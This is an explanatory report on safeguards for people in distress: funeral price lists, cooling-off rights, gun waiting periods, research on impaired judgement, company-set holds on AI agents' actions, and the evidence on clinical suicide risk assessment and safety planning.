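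Phones can also provide data for detecting drinking. *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use, and Tobacco* describes a study that followed 38 young adults with hazardous drinking habits for 28 days. An app recorded their movements, calls, texts and typing speed, and researchers texted them each morning to ask about the previous day's drinking. The researchers then trained software to distinguish between periods of no, low-risk and high-risk drinking. A larger study collected data on location, movement and phone use from 241 people on ten weekend nights. Other researchers have tried to detect drinking from the way people walk, as in *An Artificial Neural Network for Movement Pattern Analysis*, or from the motion sensors in wearable devices, as in *Virtual Breathalyzer*.

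These methods would not transfer easily to ordinary chats. The participants had agreed to let an app track them, and the 38 young adults all drank heavily, so drinking was much more common among them than among the general public. A chatbot company usually has no record of its users' movements or what they drank yesterday. Some of the useful signals are also not very specific to the individual. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* reports that heavy drinking was associated with the time of day and the day of the week, and with screen use and key presses. A chatbot company can tell that someone is writing at 1 a.m. on a Sunday, but that person may be a nurse on a night shift.

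There is less research on detecting drunkenness from text alone. *A Computational Approach to Automatic Prediction of Drunk Texting* (2016) describes what its researchers believed was the first quantitative attempt to do so. They used tweets whose hashtags indicated whether the writer was drunk, but people who announce their drunkenness in public may write differently from those who hide it or haven't noticed it. A current language model would probably recognise more drunken messages than the software of 2016, but it can't recover signs that a careful drinker or a spelling corrector has removed.

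A user who says she is drunk differs from one the software only guesses is drunk. Suppose the widow writes at midnight that she has finished a bottle of wine and wants to accept an offer on her house. The chatbot can suggest that she wait until morning and offer to draft some questions for the estate agent. If she was joking, the suggestion does little harm. But if she doesn't mention wine and the software infers it from the hour and three typing errors, telling her she seems drunk may insult someone who is merely tired or has dyslexia. The chatbot would do better to give advice that also makes sense for a sober person, such as sleeping on any decision to sell a house.

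A chatbot that waits for users to say they have been drinking would miss many of them, partly because people who have been drinking often don't realise how impaired they are. A ban on serving drunk customers is sensible, but most of Minnesota's bars served people who looked very drunk. Their staff mainly lacked a reason to refuse, which training and inspections can provide. Chatbot companies may lack motivation too, but inspections can't help them detect drunkenness that doesn't show in a user's text. If a regulator fined a company for every drunk user it missed, the company would probably flag more people who type badly.

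## Protections for everyone in a risky setting: funeral prices, cooling-off rights and waiting periods

Lawmakers often protect everyone by default in settings where many people are likely to be grieving, under pressure or enraged. Such a rule is worthwhile only if it burdens calm people little and changes what the others do. Funeral price lists, the right to cancel a doorstep sale and waiting periods for guns differ considerably in both respects.

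### Itemised prices for every mourner

A widow usually has to buy a funeral within days of her husband's death. She has probably never bought one before, and shopping around is awkward once a funeral director has collected the body. If the director quotes a single price for a package, she can't tell how much of it pays for things she doesn't want.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, introduced the Funeral Rule in 1984. The FTC tells funeral providers in its guidance that they must give customers accurate, itemised prices. Directors must offer a written General Price List before discussing arrangements, according to the website PolicyRisk. Anyone who asks about funerals in person gets a copy to keep, and Heartland Cremation's *General Price List* states that the person need not be planning a funeral.

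The list must also correct mistakes a dazed customer could easily make. The FTC's *Funeral Industry Practices Rule* requires it to state that customers may choose only the items they want, that local law does not always require embalming, and that a basic service fee is the only charge they can't decline. Funeral directors may not make anyone buy a casket for a direct cremation, one with no ceremony beforehand. An FTC compliance guide puts the penalty at up to $43,792 per violation.

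The funeral director does not have to judge how upset a customer is. A calm customer spends a few minutes reading the price list and may save money, while a grieving customer can give it to a relative who is thinking more clearly.

Whether the rule lowers what mourners pay is much less certain. In January 2024 the FTC announced that its staff, posing as customers, had phoned more than 250 funeral homes. It sent warning letters to 39, mostly because they had refused to give prices or given inconsistent ones. In 2015 the Funeral Consumers Alliance and the Consumer Federation of America found that some funeral homes charged at least twice as much as others in the same area for the same service. Such large differences three decades after the rule began suggest that many families still go to one funeral home and pay what it asks. The list makes comparison possible, but the widow still has to contact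 a second funeral home while newly bereaved.

### The right to cancel a doorstep sale

Doorstep selling puts people under a different kind of strain. At FTC hearings in 1971, witnesses described householders who bought things mainly to get a salesman out of the living room. People at home can't end a sales pitch by walking out, as they could in a shop, and many find it rude to ask a guest to leave. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, recounts one witness's story of a salesman who told a widow with three children that a set of encyclopedias was a "ticket to college".

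The FTC's rule, in force since 1974, gives buyers three days to cancel most doorstep purchases, and sellers must tell them so in writing. Three days seems sensible because the pressure should end soon after the salesman leaves. Sovern quotes the economists Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh, who argue that a cooling-off period works if the buyer's judgement returns to normal before the period ends.

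Yet few buyers cancel. In 2010 Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought were subject to such rules. Two hundred, mostly home-improvement contractors, agreed to answer questions, and 155 of the 200 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Of those 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did.

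Nine in ten of the businesses did not take part, and the sample contained no pure door-to-door sellers, who had become rare. But a 1981 survey for the FTC points the same way. Researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and none of those who had bought something covered by the rule had used it to cancel. Most were content with their purchases. Also, 82% received their purchases only after the three days were over, too late to cancel if the goods turned out to be faulty. Among the few dissatisfied buyers who took no action, 27% said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson, so some of them still felt social pressure after the visit.

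Customers seem more likely to use their right to cancel when sellers tell them about it out loud. Among Sovern's sellers who relied on the written notice alone, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also raised it in conversation. This was not an experiment, and sellers who mention the right may differ in other ways. But more open sellers would probably have happier customers and fewer cancellations, which makes the difference more convincing. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

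The right to cancel may help buyers even if few of them use it. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern conceded that sellers might be offering better deals because customers can back out. Several state officials had told the FTC that complaints fell sharply after their states introduced cancellation rights. In Michigan, however, only 7 of 68 people who complained about a doorstep sale had asked the seller to cancel within three days. Sellers who have never lost a sale through cancellation have little reason to change their pitch.

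The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016) describes Australian research by Paul Harrison of Deakin University, which found that telephone and doorstep sellers used the cooling-off period to push people into unnecessary purchases. People agree more easily when they believe they can cancel later. Harrison's test subjects almost never cancelled, even when it might have been in their interest. In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, Harrison attributes this partly to people's tendency to defend a choice once they own what they chose.

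More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said the cooling-off right had cost them nothing or very little. That may help explain why lawmakers keep it, although *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) attributes its survival to a series of new justifications for a rule that had not solved the original problem.

### Waiting periods for guns

A waiting period delays the product itself, so a customer who chooses a gun can collect it only some days later. In January 2024, six US states and the District of Columbia had a waiting period for all firearms, and four more states had one for certain types, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The delay is meant for people in a rage or a suicidal crisis, both of which often pass quickly. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*,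 cite research in which periods of intense suicidal thinking lasted only a few hours on average.

The best-known evaluation is by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*. They collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014 and compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change elsewhere over the same years. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the model was:

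ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background check + other factors

The state effect accounts for permanent differences in violence between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that happen in every state at once. The waiting-period term is 1 in years when a state had a waiting period and 0 otherwise. For gun homicides, β was −0.186. Since e^−0.186 is about 0.83, a waiting period was associated with a 17% lower gun homicide rate. Gun suicides were 7–11% lower.

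States choose their own laws, so a state might adopt a waiting period just as it was becoming safer for other reasons. The federal Brady Act provided a better test. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required a five-day wait for handguns unless a state already had strict enough checks or could check buyers instantly, and 19 states had a waiting period only because of it. Luca and colleagues again found about 17% fewer gun homicides, along with 6% fewer gun suicides.

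When the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend and included their full set of controls, the drop in gun suicides shrank to about 1%, which could easily be chance. The drop in gun homicides shrank too, but only to about 12%.

*Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found the reverse, with fewer gun suicides and no clear change in homicides. This result is easier to explain. In an earlier draft, Edwards and colleagues pointed out that most criminals get their guns through theft, acquaintances or private sales, so a delay at the gun shop should hardly affect them. But many people who die by gun suicide bought the gun recently, and some decide within hours. Waiting periods might still prevent some killings by reducing impulse purchases. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) found that during a nationwide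 rush to buy guns that began in late 2012, handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays than elsewhere, and homicide rates were 3% lower.

Later researchers also questioned the statistics. When states adopt a law in different years, the traditional method partly compares late adopters with early adopters, whose death rates may still be changing because of their own law. Donohue and colleagues instead compared adopters only with states whose laws did not change. On the same county records, the traditional method gave a 7% drop in gun suicides, while the corrected method gave a 3.3% drop that was only weakly significant.

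Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, modelled ten kinds of gun law together to separate their effects. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley, who accounted for how far people live from a state without a waiting period. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, used data going back to 1959.

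| Study | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 7–11% fewer in the main models | 17% fewer with guns |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2–5% fewer | No clear change |
| Donohue and colleagues | 3.3% fewer | Not estimated |
| Schell and colleagues | 2% fewer (95% range: 9% fewer to 6% more) | 1% fewer with guns (13% fewer to 14% more) |
| Arnold and Priestley, in ICPSR | About 5% fewer | Not estimated |
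| Hadah and colleagues | 12% fewer | Not estimated |

The highest estimate for suicides is the least convincing. Hadah and colleagues report a drop of 0.92 gun suicides per 100,000 people overall but 14.4 per 100,000 among white people. Most Americans are white, so a drop that large among them should have produced a far bigger overall drop. Suicides by other methods also fell in some groups, which a delay in buying guns can't easily explain.

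The studies also differ on who benefits. Donohue and colleagues found the clearest effect among people aged 21 to 34, whose gun suicides fell by 6.1%, while Hadah and colleagues found the largest effect among people over 55. A legislature that had read only one of these papers might have limited the waiting period to one age group and missed the people it helps most. Because the wait applies to every buyer, legislators don't have to settle who benefits most before passing it.

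In 2005, according to Public Health Law Research, reviewers of seven studies could not tell whether waiting periods for buying guns worked. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, found moderate evidence that they reduce gun suicides and total homicides. Later work makes a 2–5% drop in gun suicides the most believable estimate and leaves the effect on homicides uncertain. In its final scheduled review, of 207 studies, RAND (2026) announced more confidence in the evidence on permits to buy guns, but not on waiting periods.

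About 27,000 Americans a year kill themselves with guns, so a 3% reduction is roughly 800 people. Some of them may use another method, but Arnold and Priestley estimate that total suicides still fall by 2%. They also found that the laws work best in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one, where a buyer can't avoid the wait with a short drive. Waiting periods don't delay access to guns already in the home.

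Most other buyers only have to wait a few days for a gun they will own for decades. The delay is much worse for someone who wants a gun because a violent former partner has threatened to come round that night. Even a few such cases matter when the benefit of the delay is a few per cent.

### Why people misjudge what they will want

One theory in behavioural economics of why delay might help is the hot–cold empathy gap, described by the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein. According to this theory, people in one emotional or bodily state misjudge what they would want or do in another. Someone in a "hot" state, such as anger, craving or hunger, acts as if it will last, while someone in a "cold" state underestimates how strongly a hot state will affect them.

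Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested the idea with snacks in 1998. They asked 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. They also varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose. The options included fruit and less healthy things such as chocolate bars. These are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack:

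| | Would be hungry on delivery | Would have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Had just eaten when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers did take their future hunger into account, since they asked for more chocolate when the delivery was due late in the afternoon. But their hunger when they chose, which would be irrelevant a week later, added another 16 to 22 percentage points. In 2007, Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found that shoppers make a similar mistake when ordering winter clothing from catalogues, buying too readily on cold days. Customers were about 4% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F (17°C) lower on the day they ordered it.

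If the gap is real, a delay should help whenever it outlasts the hot state. A rule that makes an angry man wait lets him decide again later, when he may want something else. The same reasoning supports advance commitment, in which people restrict themselves while they are calm, as British customers do when they ask their bank to block gambling payments.

The theory predicts that many people won't sign up for a voluntary commitment, because calm people underestimate how badly they will be tempted. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that locked their money until a date or a sum they had chosen. Only 28% took it, although the offer substantially raised average savings across everyone who received it. A voluntary lock would therefore miss most people, which is one argument for a delay that applies to everyone.

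The theory also helps to explain why gun buyers and doorstep customers behave so differently. A gun buyer who has second thoughts during the waiting period can simply stay at home, because the shop won't deliver the gun. A doorstep customer who has second thoughts must find the form, write to the seller and perhaps disappoint a salesperson they liked. Laziness and embarrassment therefore make waiting periods more effective and cooling-off rights less so.

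Waiting does not always improve a decision, however. In a 1984 study of childbirth, Jay Christensen-Szalanski found that women tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia a month beforehand, changed their minds during active labour and changed back afterwards. A rule that held them to the earlier choice, or made them wait a few hours for pain relief, would have been cruel. Waiting periods suit decisions that can be postponed and intense states that pass soon. The widow's grief may last two years, so it will outlast a wait of three or five days, though the wine may wear off overnight.

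### Tiredness and money worries

The evidence that exhausted people decide badly depends on the kind of exhaustion. For years the leading theory was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that each effort runs down. In the best-known experiment, published in 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and told some of them to eat only radishes. The radish eaters then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those allowed the chocolate kept going for 19. A 2010 review of the published studies put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

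The effect almost vanished when many laboratories ran the same experiment under a plan fixed in advance. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, led a second attempt with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, and the effect was 0.06. At that size, the average depleted person does worse than about 52% of rested people, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Another project that year, with 12 laboratories and a different task, measured an effect of 0.10. A small effect may exist, but it is not a good reason for a chatbot to restrict users who have had a long day of difficult choices.

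The effects of sleep loss are much better established. In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined 70 studies of short-term sleep deprivation and found that lapses of attention increased by about 0.78 standard deviations. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was only 0.13 and could have been due to chance. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, some of the 48 healthy adults spent only four or six hours in bed each night for two weeks. By the end, they performed as poorly on some tests as people do after one or two nights without sleep. After the first few days they felt only slightly sleepier, so they did not notice how much worse they were getting.

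This matters for the widow, who sleeps three hours a night and would probably say she is managing. The evidence suggests that she may overlook an extra zero in the price or a deadline in the second paragraph, but it doesn't show that she can't reason about whether to sell the house. A good safeguard would show her the amount and the recipient in large type before anything goes out, which would also help people who have slept well.

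The claim that scarcity reduces mental capacity falls somewhere in between. In 2013 Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan, Eldar Shafir and Jiaying Zhao asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine that their car needed a repair. Poorer shoppers did worse on reasoning tests when the bill was $1,500 than when it was $150, a difference the researchers compared to 13 IQ points. Richer shoppers did equally well in both cases. The team also tested 464 sugar-cane farmers in India, who scored lower before the harvest, when money was short, than after it.

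Later results were mixed. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang tested low-income Americans shortly before or after payday and found no difference in mental performance. Those tested before payday showed a stronger preference for getting money sooner, but people short of cash have good reason to want it today. In 2021 a team that repeated 20 scarcity studies reported both clear successes and clear failures. The best recent support comes from a factory experiment in India, in which Supreet Kaur and colleagues paid some workers part of their wages early. Those workers produced about 7% more and made fewer careless mistakes.

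Money worries probably distract some people while they work, but there is no good evidence that being poor makes someone unable to make decisions. A bank or chatbot that treated every user with a low balance as impaired would be relying on the weakest part of this research, and would insult many people who are careful with money because they have to be.

### Holding an agent's email until morning

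AI products increasingly act as agents that send emails, make payments and sign people up for things. An agent can do in seconds what used to require posting a letter or visiting a bank branch. A company could slow down, for every user and at every hour, the few actions that are both serious and hard to undo, so it wouldn't have to guess who is drunk, sleepless or furious.

Suppose that 10,000 users ask an agent to email a resignation letter to their employer, and that 300 of them would regret it by the next afternoon. The agent writes each letter at once but holds it until the next morning, then asks the user to confirm. If a third of the 300 change their minds in time, the hold saves 100 people from a serious mistake.

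The other 9,700 didn't need the hold. Most lose nothing, since someone who has to work a month's notice can usually wait a night to give it. But if 1% of them have a contractual deadline at midnight, the hold makes 97 people miss it, and some will have to work an extra month. The hold then substantially harms almost as many people as it helps. The company could add a button marked "this can't wait", which would spare nearly all of the 97. Some of the angry users would press it too, but if half of the 100 did, the hold would still save 50 people and do very little harm to anyone else.

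These figures are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. It could hold the letters of a random half of its users and ask both halves a month later whether they were glad they had resigned. Counting how many users withdraw a letter would not be enough, because some people withdraw a resignation they should have sent.

The design of the hold matters as much as the delay. If the agent sent the letter automatically at nine unless the user objected, the hold would resemble the doorstep rule, and judging by Sovern's numbers, few people would probably act in time. If the agent asks for a fresh confirmation instead, a user who does nothing keeps the job. A waiting period for guns works the same way. The confirmation should also be rare, because people who have to approve every restaurant booking will soon approve everything without reading it.

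A determined user can still resign in thirty seconds from an ordinary mail program, just as a gun buyer near a state border can drive across it. These ways around the delay weaken the protection, but they also limit the harm to people with good reason to hurry.

Large payments need more care. A 24-hour hold on transfers to a new recipient would help the widow if a stranger had talked her into a midnight payment for roof repairs, but it could trap a woman who is moving money before she leaves a violent husband. An agent could exempt transfers between a user's own accounts and payments below a limit the user set in advance, and leave the rest to the bank, which in Britain already has a duty to add friction. Some US laws require chatbots to remind users to take a break, which wouldn't stop a payment.

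## Suicide prevention in clinics: from risk groups to current need

A waiting period can protect someone in a suicidal crisis even if no one knows about the crisis. Doctors and nurses meet such people in person, often within hours of self-harm, and have to decide what to do for each one. For decades, many clinicians began by rating the patient as low, medium or high risk.

Clinics rated patients' suicide risk partly because hospitals have too few psychiatric beds, and too few staff to watch patients closely or phone them at home. It seemed sensible to reserve this care for the patients most likely to die. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), national guidance for mental health staff, mentions another motive, the belief that ratings protect staff from blame. The rating forms relied heavily on lasting facts such as a patient's sex, diagnosis and past attempts. High-risk patients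 were in effect a listed group, although staff chose its members by adding up points.

### Fifty years of risk factors

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years, with 3,428 estimates of how well a factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. No category of factor predicted these outcomes much better than chance, and prediction had not improved in that time.

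In their summary, Franklin and Ribeiro put random guessing at about 50% accuracy and the best single factors at not much more than 60%. If a psychiatrist saw two patients, one of whom would later attempt suicide, a good risk factor would help her identify the right one roughly six times in ten. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time, and they followed people for nearly ten years on average, so they provide little evidence about warning signs in the hours before a crisis.

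In the UK, 17 people die by suicide every day. According to NHS England, five of them are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

This figure makes the ratings look slightly worse than they are. If staff rate 90% of patients as low risk and 80% of the deaths occur among them, the other 10% account for 20% of the deaths, and each is a little more than twice as likely to die as a patient rated low risk. The ratings therefore provide some information, but a hospital that sent low-risk patients home without help would fail to help most of those who later die.

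### What machine learning added

Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that software combining hundreds of factors would do much better, and cited early work with about 90% accuracy. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of such software, covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the software flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged patients who went on to have the predicted outcome, was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. The software was about as accurate as traditional questionnaires.

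Some of the more impressive results came from artificial samples. In one study of 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% had harmed themselves, and 90% of the software's flags were correct. Across the studies that followed whole groups of patients, only about 2% harmed themselves within a year. At that rate, about 18% of the same software's flags would be correct.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a single hypothetical algorithm would perform in different populations. They assumed that it is ten times as likely to flag someone who will come to harm as someone who won't, which is slightly better than the average they found.

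| Population and outcome within a year | Share affected | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| General public, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Recently left a psychiatric hospital, suicide | 0.5% | 5% |
| Recently treated in hospital for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| Recently treated in hospital for self-harm, repeat self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The last row is less useful than it looks, because staff mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks, and fewer people come to harm in that time than over a longer period. In the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. Even if a flag were twice as informative as in the table, only 30% of flags for those four weeks would be correct. A brief danger is therefore harder to predict in one respect than a lasting one, because fewer people are in it at any time.

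A chatbot company that tried to predict which users will die by suicide would be in the situation shown in the first row, where only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Chatbots' crisis detection has the much easier task of recognising that a user who writes that she wants to die needs help now.

### Why guidelines turned against sorting

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told staff in *Self-harm* (2022) not to use questionnaires or low, medium and high ratings to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Australian and New Zealand psychiatrists had adopted a similar position in 2016. NHS England went further in 2025, calling fixed risk categories "unacceptable" and extending the advice to all mental health practitioners in England.

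In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) argue that NICE was far too confident. Its evidence review on risk assessment included only two studies, which compared how well different professionals predicted repeat self-harm. Neither tested whether patients did better or worse when a clinic used a prediction tool. The committee feared that hospitals would use low scores to deny care, but Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that staff without a tool can also deny care, and nobody has measured which happens more often.

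Fazel helped to develop several prediction tools and so has a stake in the argument, but the criticism of the evidence is fair. The later review by Spittal and colleagues supports NICE's low opinion of the tools' accuracy, but it doesn't show that using them harms patients. Trials under way in the United States might settle that question. American guidance is less critical of the tools. The 2024 guideline from the departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense treats screening with validated questions as part of routine care, and leaves open whether prediction software helps.

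The value of a risk test depends largely on what happens to the patients it flags. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which follow-up contact could be cost-effective even if the test caught only 17% of future cases, provided it did not flag 95% of other patients. A wrongly flagged patient would only get an unnecessary phone call. But because the call is cheap, a hospital could also offer it to everyone, including the 83% of future cases that the test would miss.

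### How fast suicidal thoughts change

Less than 1% of research on suicide risk factors has looked at periods of a week or less. To fill the gap, researchers began to question people several times a day through their phones. *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) reports two such studies. The first recruited 54 adults from online forums, all of whom had attempted suicide in the past year, and followed them for 28 days. The second followed 36 psychiatric inpatients during hospital stays that averaged ten days.

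Participants in two studies used a phone app to rate how strongly they wanted to die, how strongly they intended to act and how well they could resist. They did this four times a day, at intervals of four to eight hours. In both studies, more than a quarter of the ratings differed from the next one by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how much that person's answers usually varied. Nearly all participants had at least one change this large. They tended to have stronger suicidal thoughts when they felt hopeless or lonely. But once the researchers accounted for current suicidal thoughts, those feelings did not help predict how the thoughts would change over the next few hours.

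These figures are stronger evidence of frequent change than of large change. One standard deviation is a small change for someone whose answers vary little, and careless answers would also produce jumps. Participants in the first study answered a little under half of the prompts they could have received, so the researchers may have missed some of the worst hours.

A later study, *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days and collected 20,255 answers. The researchers asked questions hours apart and, at times, every ten minutes for an hour. The estimated average length of a period of severe suicidal desire was 9.5 hours with the widely spaced questions and 1.4 hours with the frequent ones. Periods of strong intent were shorter than periods of strong desire.

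If a severe period lasts about an hour and a half, a rating made at Tuesday's appointment is a poor guide to the patient's state that night. This is the field's best argument for basing protection on a person's current state, although the evidence comes from people who already had suicidal thoughts and agreed to record them.

### Why history still matters

The same studies also show lasting differences between people. These differences accounted for about half of the variation in suicidal thoughts in Kleiman and colleagues' first study, and about two-thirds among the inpatients. Some people had much worse weeks than others, even though each person's suicidal thoughts also rose and fell.

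Past events also raise the risk for a long time. According to the base rates used by Spittal and colleagues, a patient who has just left a psychiatric hospital is about 50 times as likely to die by suicide within a year as a member of the general public, and a patient recently treated in hospital for self-harm is about 200 times as likely. In 2017 Daniel Chung and colleagues combined 100 studies of patients discharged from psychiatric care. The suicide rate was 1,132 per 100,000 person-years in the first three months and still 277 in studies that followed patients for more than ten years, many times the rate in the general population.

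*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) calls past self-harm and suicide attempts the most reliable indicators of future risk, and notes that most AI systems have no access to this history. This is compatible with Franklin and Ribeiro's results, because even the best of many weak predictors can be too weak to base anyone's care on. A past attempt is a good reason to ask more questions, but most people who have made one will not die by suicide.

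Brief episodes can recur for years. In a German study, *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, 66% of participants who had ever had suicidal thoughts reported that the thoughts had persisted for more than a year, and 75% had had more than one episode. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* describes the fluid vulnerability theory, in which a crisis is a short-lived state on top of a lasting vulnerability that differs from person to person.

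Rapid change also makes a dangerous state hard to detect. If a patient has three severe periods a week, each lasting 1.4 hours, at random times, the chance that any of them overlaps with a one-hour weekly appointment is about 4%. A psychiatrist who asks only how the patient feels now will almost always be asking at a calmer time, and a truthful answer could easily give false reassurance.

### Asking what the patient needs

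Suppose the widow tells her doctor in March that she often thinks about dying. On an old form she might have scored as low risk, since she is a woman with no psychiatric history and no past attempts. Under the newer guidance, the doctor asks what makes the thoughts stronger and what keeps them away. She says they come after midnight when she has been drinking and fade when she talks to her sister. The doctor can use these answers to plan help with her sleep and drinking, and can note her sister's phone number.

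NICE recommends that people who have harmed themselves receive a full assessment from a mental health professional as early as possible. The assessment covers the patient's history, present circumstances, sources of support and upcoming events that might be difficult. Clinicians therefore still discuss the patient's history, but they no longer score it to decide treatment.

NICE also keeps some group-based rules. It recommends that children, older people and people with learning disabilities be assessed by specialists with experience of the relevant group. With older patients, these specialists should look for loneliness and cognitive impairment, and keep in mind that suicide after self-harm is more common at that age. A patient's age helps determine who assesses them and what the assessor asks, but staff may not use it as a reason to withhold psychological treatment.

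Hospital staff must not use a breath or blood alcohol test as a reason to postpone the assessment. If the patient is too drunk to take part, staff should keep checking and do the assessment as soon as possible. Bartenders follow the opposite rule and stop serving customers who are drunk. A chatbot that ended conversations with drunk users would be acting like the bartender when it should follow the hospital's rule.

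The new approach still sets priorities. NICE considered follow-up within 48 hours ideal for everyone, because repeat self-harm is most likely in the first two or three days. But its committee worried about staffing and recommended the 48-hour limit only for patients with "ongoing safety concerns". A sceptic could fairly say that this still sorts patients into groups. However, staff are judging a present problem and can revise that judgement the next day, and patients without urgent concerns should still get an assessment and a plan for further care.

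### A plan for the next crisis

A safety plan is a short document that a patient writes with a clinician's help, usually once the worst of a crisis has passed. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the best-known version, which has six steps:

1. The patient lists personal warning signs, such as an anniversary or a particular train of thought.
2. The patient writes down things to do alone that have helped before.
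3. The next step names people and places that offer distraction.
4. If distraction fails, the patient turns to friends or relatives who have agreed to help in a crisis.
5. The plan gives contact details for professionals and crisis lines, such as Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK or 988 in the United States.
6. The patient and clinician agree on how to make the patient's surroundings safer.

The plan addresses the hot–cold empathy gap by letting the patient decide while calm what to do when the thoughts return. It also doesn't rely on someone else noticing a brief state, because the patient is always there when it begins. The patient keeps the plan and decides who else sees it. Naming helpers in advance resembles choosing a second contact, which some British financial firms invite customers to do, and ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature.

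In 2018 Stanley and colleagues published a study of 1,640 patients who had come to nine emergency departments for US military veterans because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour but did not need to be admitted. At five of the hospitals, 1,186 patients wrote a safety plan and then received follow-up phone calls, starting within 72 hours. At the other four, 454 patients received the usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behaviour (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). If the programme caused the difference, it prevented suicidal behaviour in about one of every 44 patients.

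Patients were not randomly assigned to the programme, so the two groups of hospitals may have differed in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the phone calls. Patients in the programme were about twice as likely to attend outpatient mental health treatment, which may explain part of the benefit.

A smaller trial did use random assignment. In 2017 Craig Bryan and colleagues asked 97 US soldiers either to write a similar crisis plan or to sign a "contract for safety", a promise not to attempt suicide. Within six months, an estimated 5% of those with a plan had attempted suicide, compared with 19% of those with a contract. The difference is large, but only eight soldiers in total made an attempt.

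Later research also favours safety planning, with some reservations. In 2021, Chani Nuij and colleagues combined six studies with 3,536 participants and found that safety plans and similar measures reduced suicidal behaviour by 43%. They found no clear effect on suicidal thoughts, which makes sense if a plan mainly helps people get through an episode.

In 2023 Edwin Boudreaux and colleagues reported a trial in which eight American emergency departments improved their screening and safety planning, with the order of departments chosen at random. Before the change, 21% of the patients in the study died by suicide or needed urgent suicide-related care within six months. The figure was 22% while the departments were introducing the new procedures and 15% afterwards. Other changes may have contributed to the drop, because the comparison is partly between earlier and later years.

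The evidence on follow-up contact alone is weaker. In 2015 Allison Milner and colleagues reviewed trials of phone calls, letters and postcards after self-harm. They found about a third fewer repeat episodes per person, but no clear reduction in the number of people who repeated self-harm or died by suicide.

Remote help can even do harm. In 2022 Gregory Simon and colleagues published a trial with 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. The researchers offered some of them an online course in coping skills with a little support from a coach, and others regular contact with a care manager, mostly through online messages. Compared with usual care, the risk of self-harm over 18 months was 29% higher among those offered the course and about the same among those offered a care manager. The increase was only just statistically significant, and many patients hardly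 used the course. Still, a company can't assume that a supportive message is harmless because it is cheap to send and kindly worded.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

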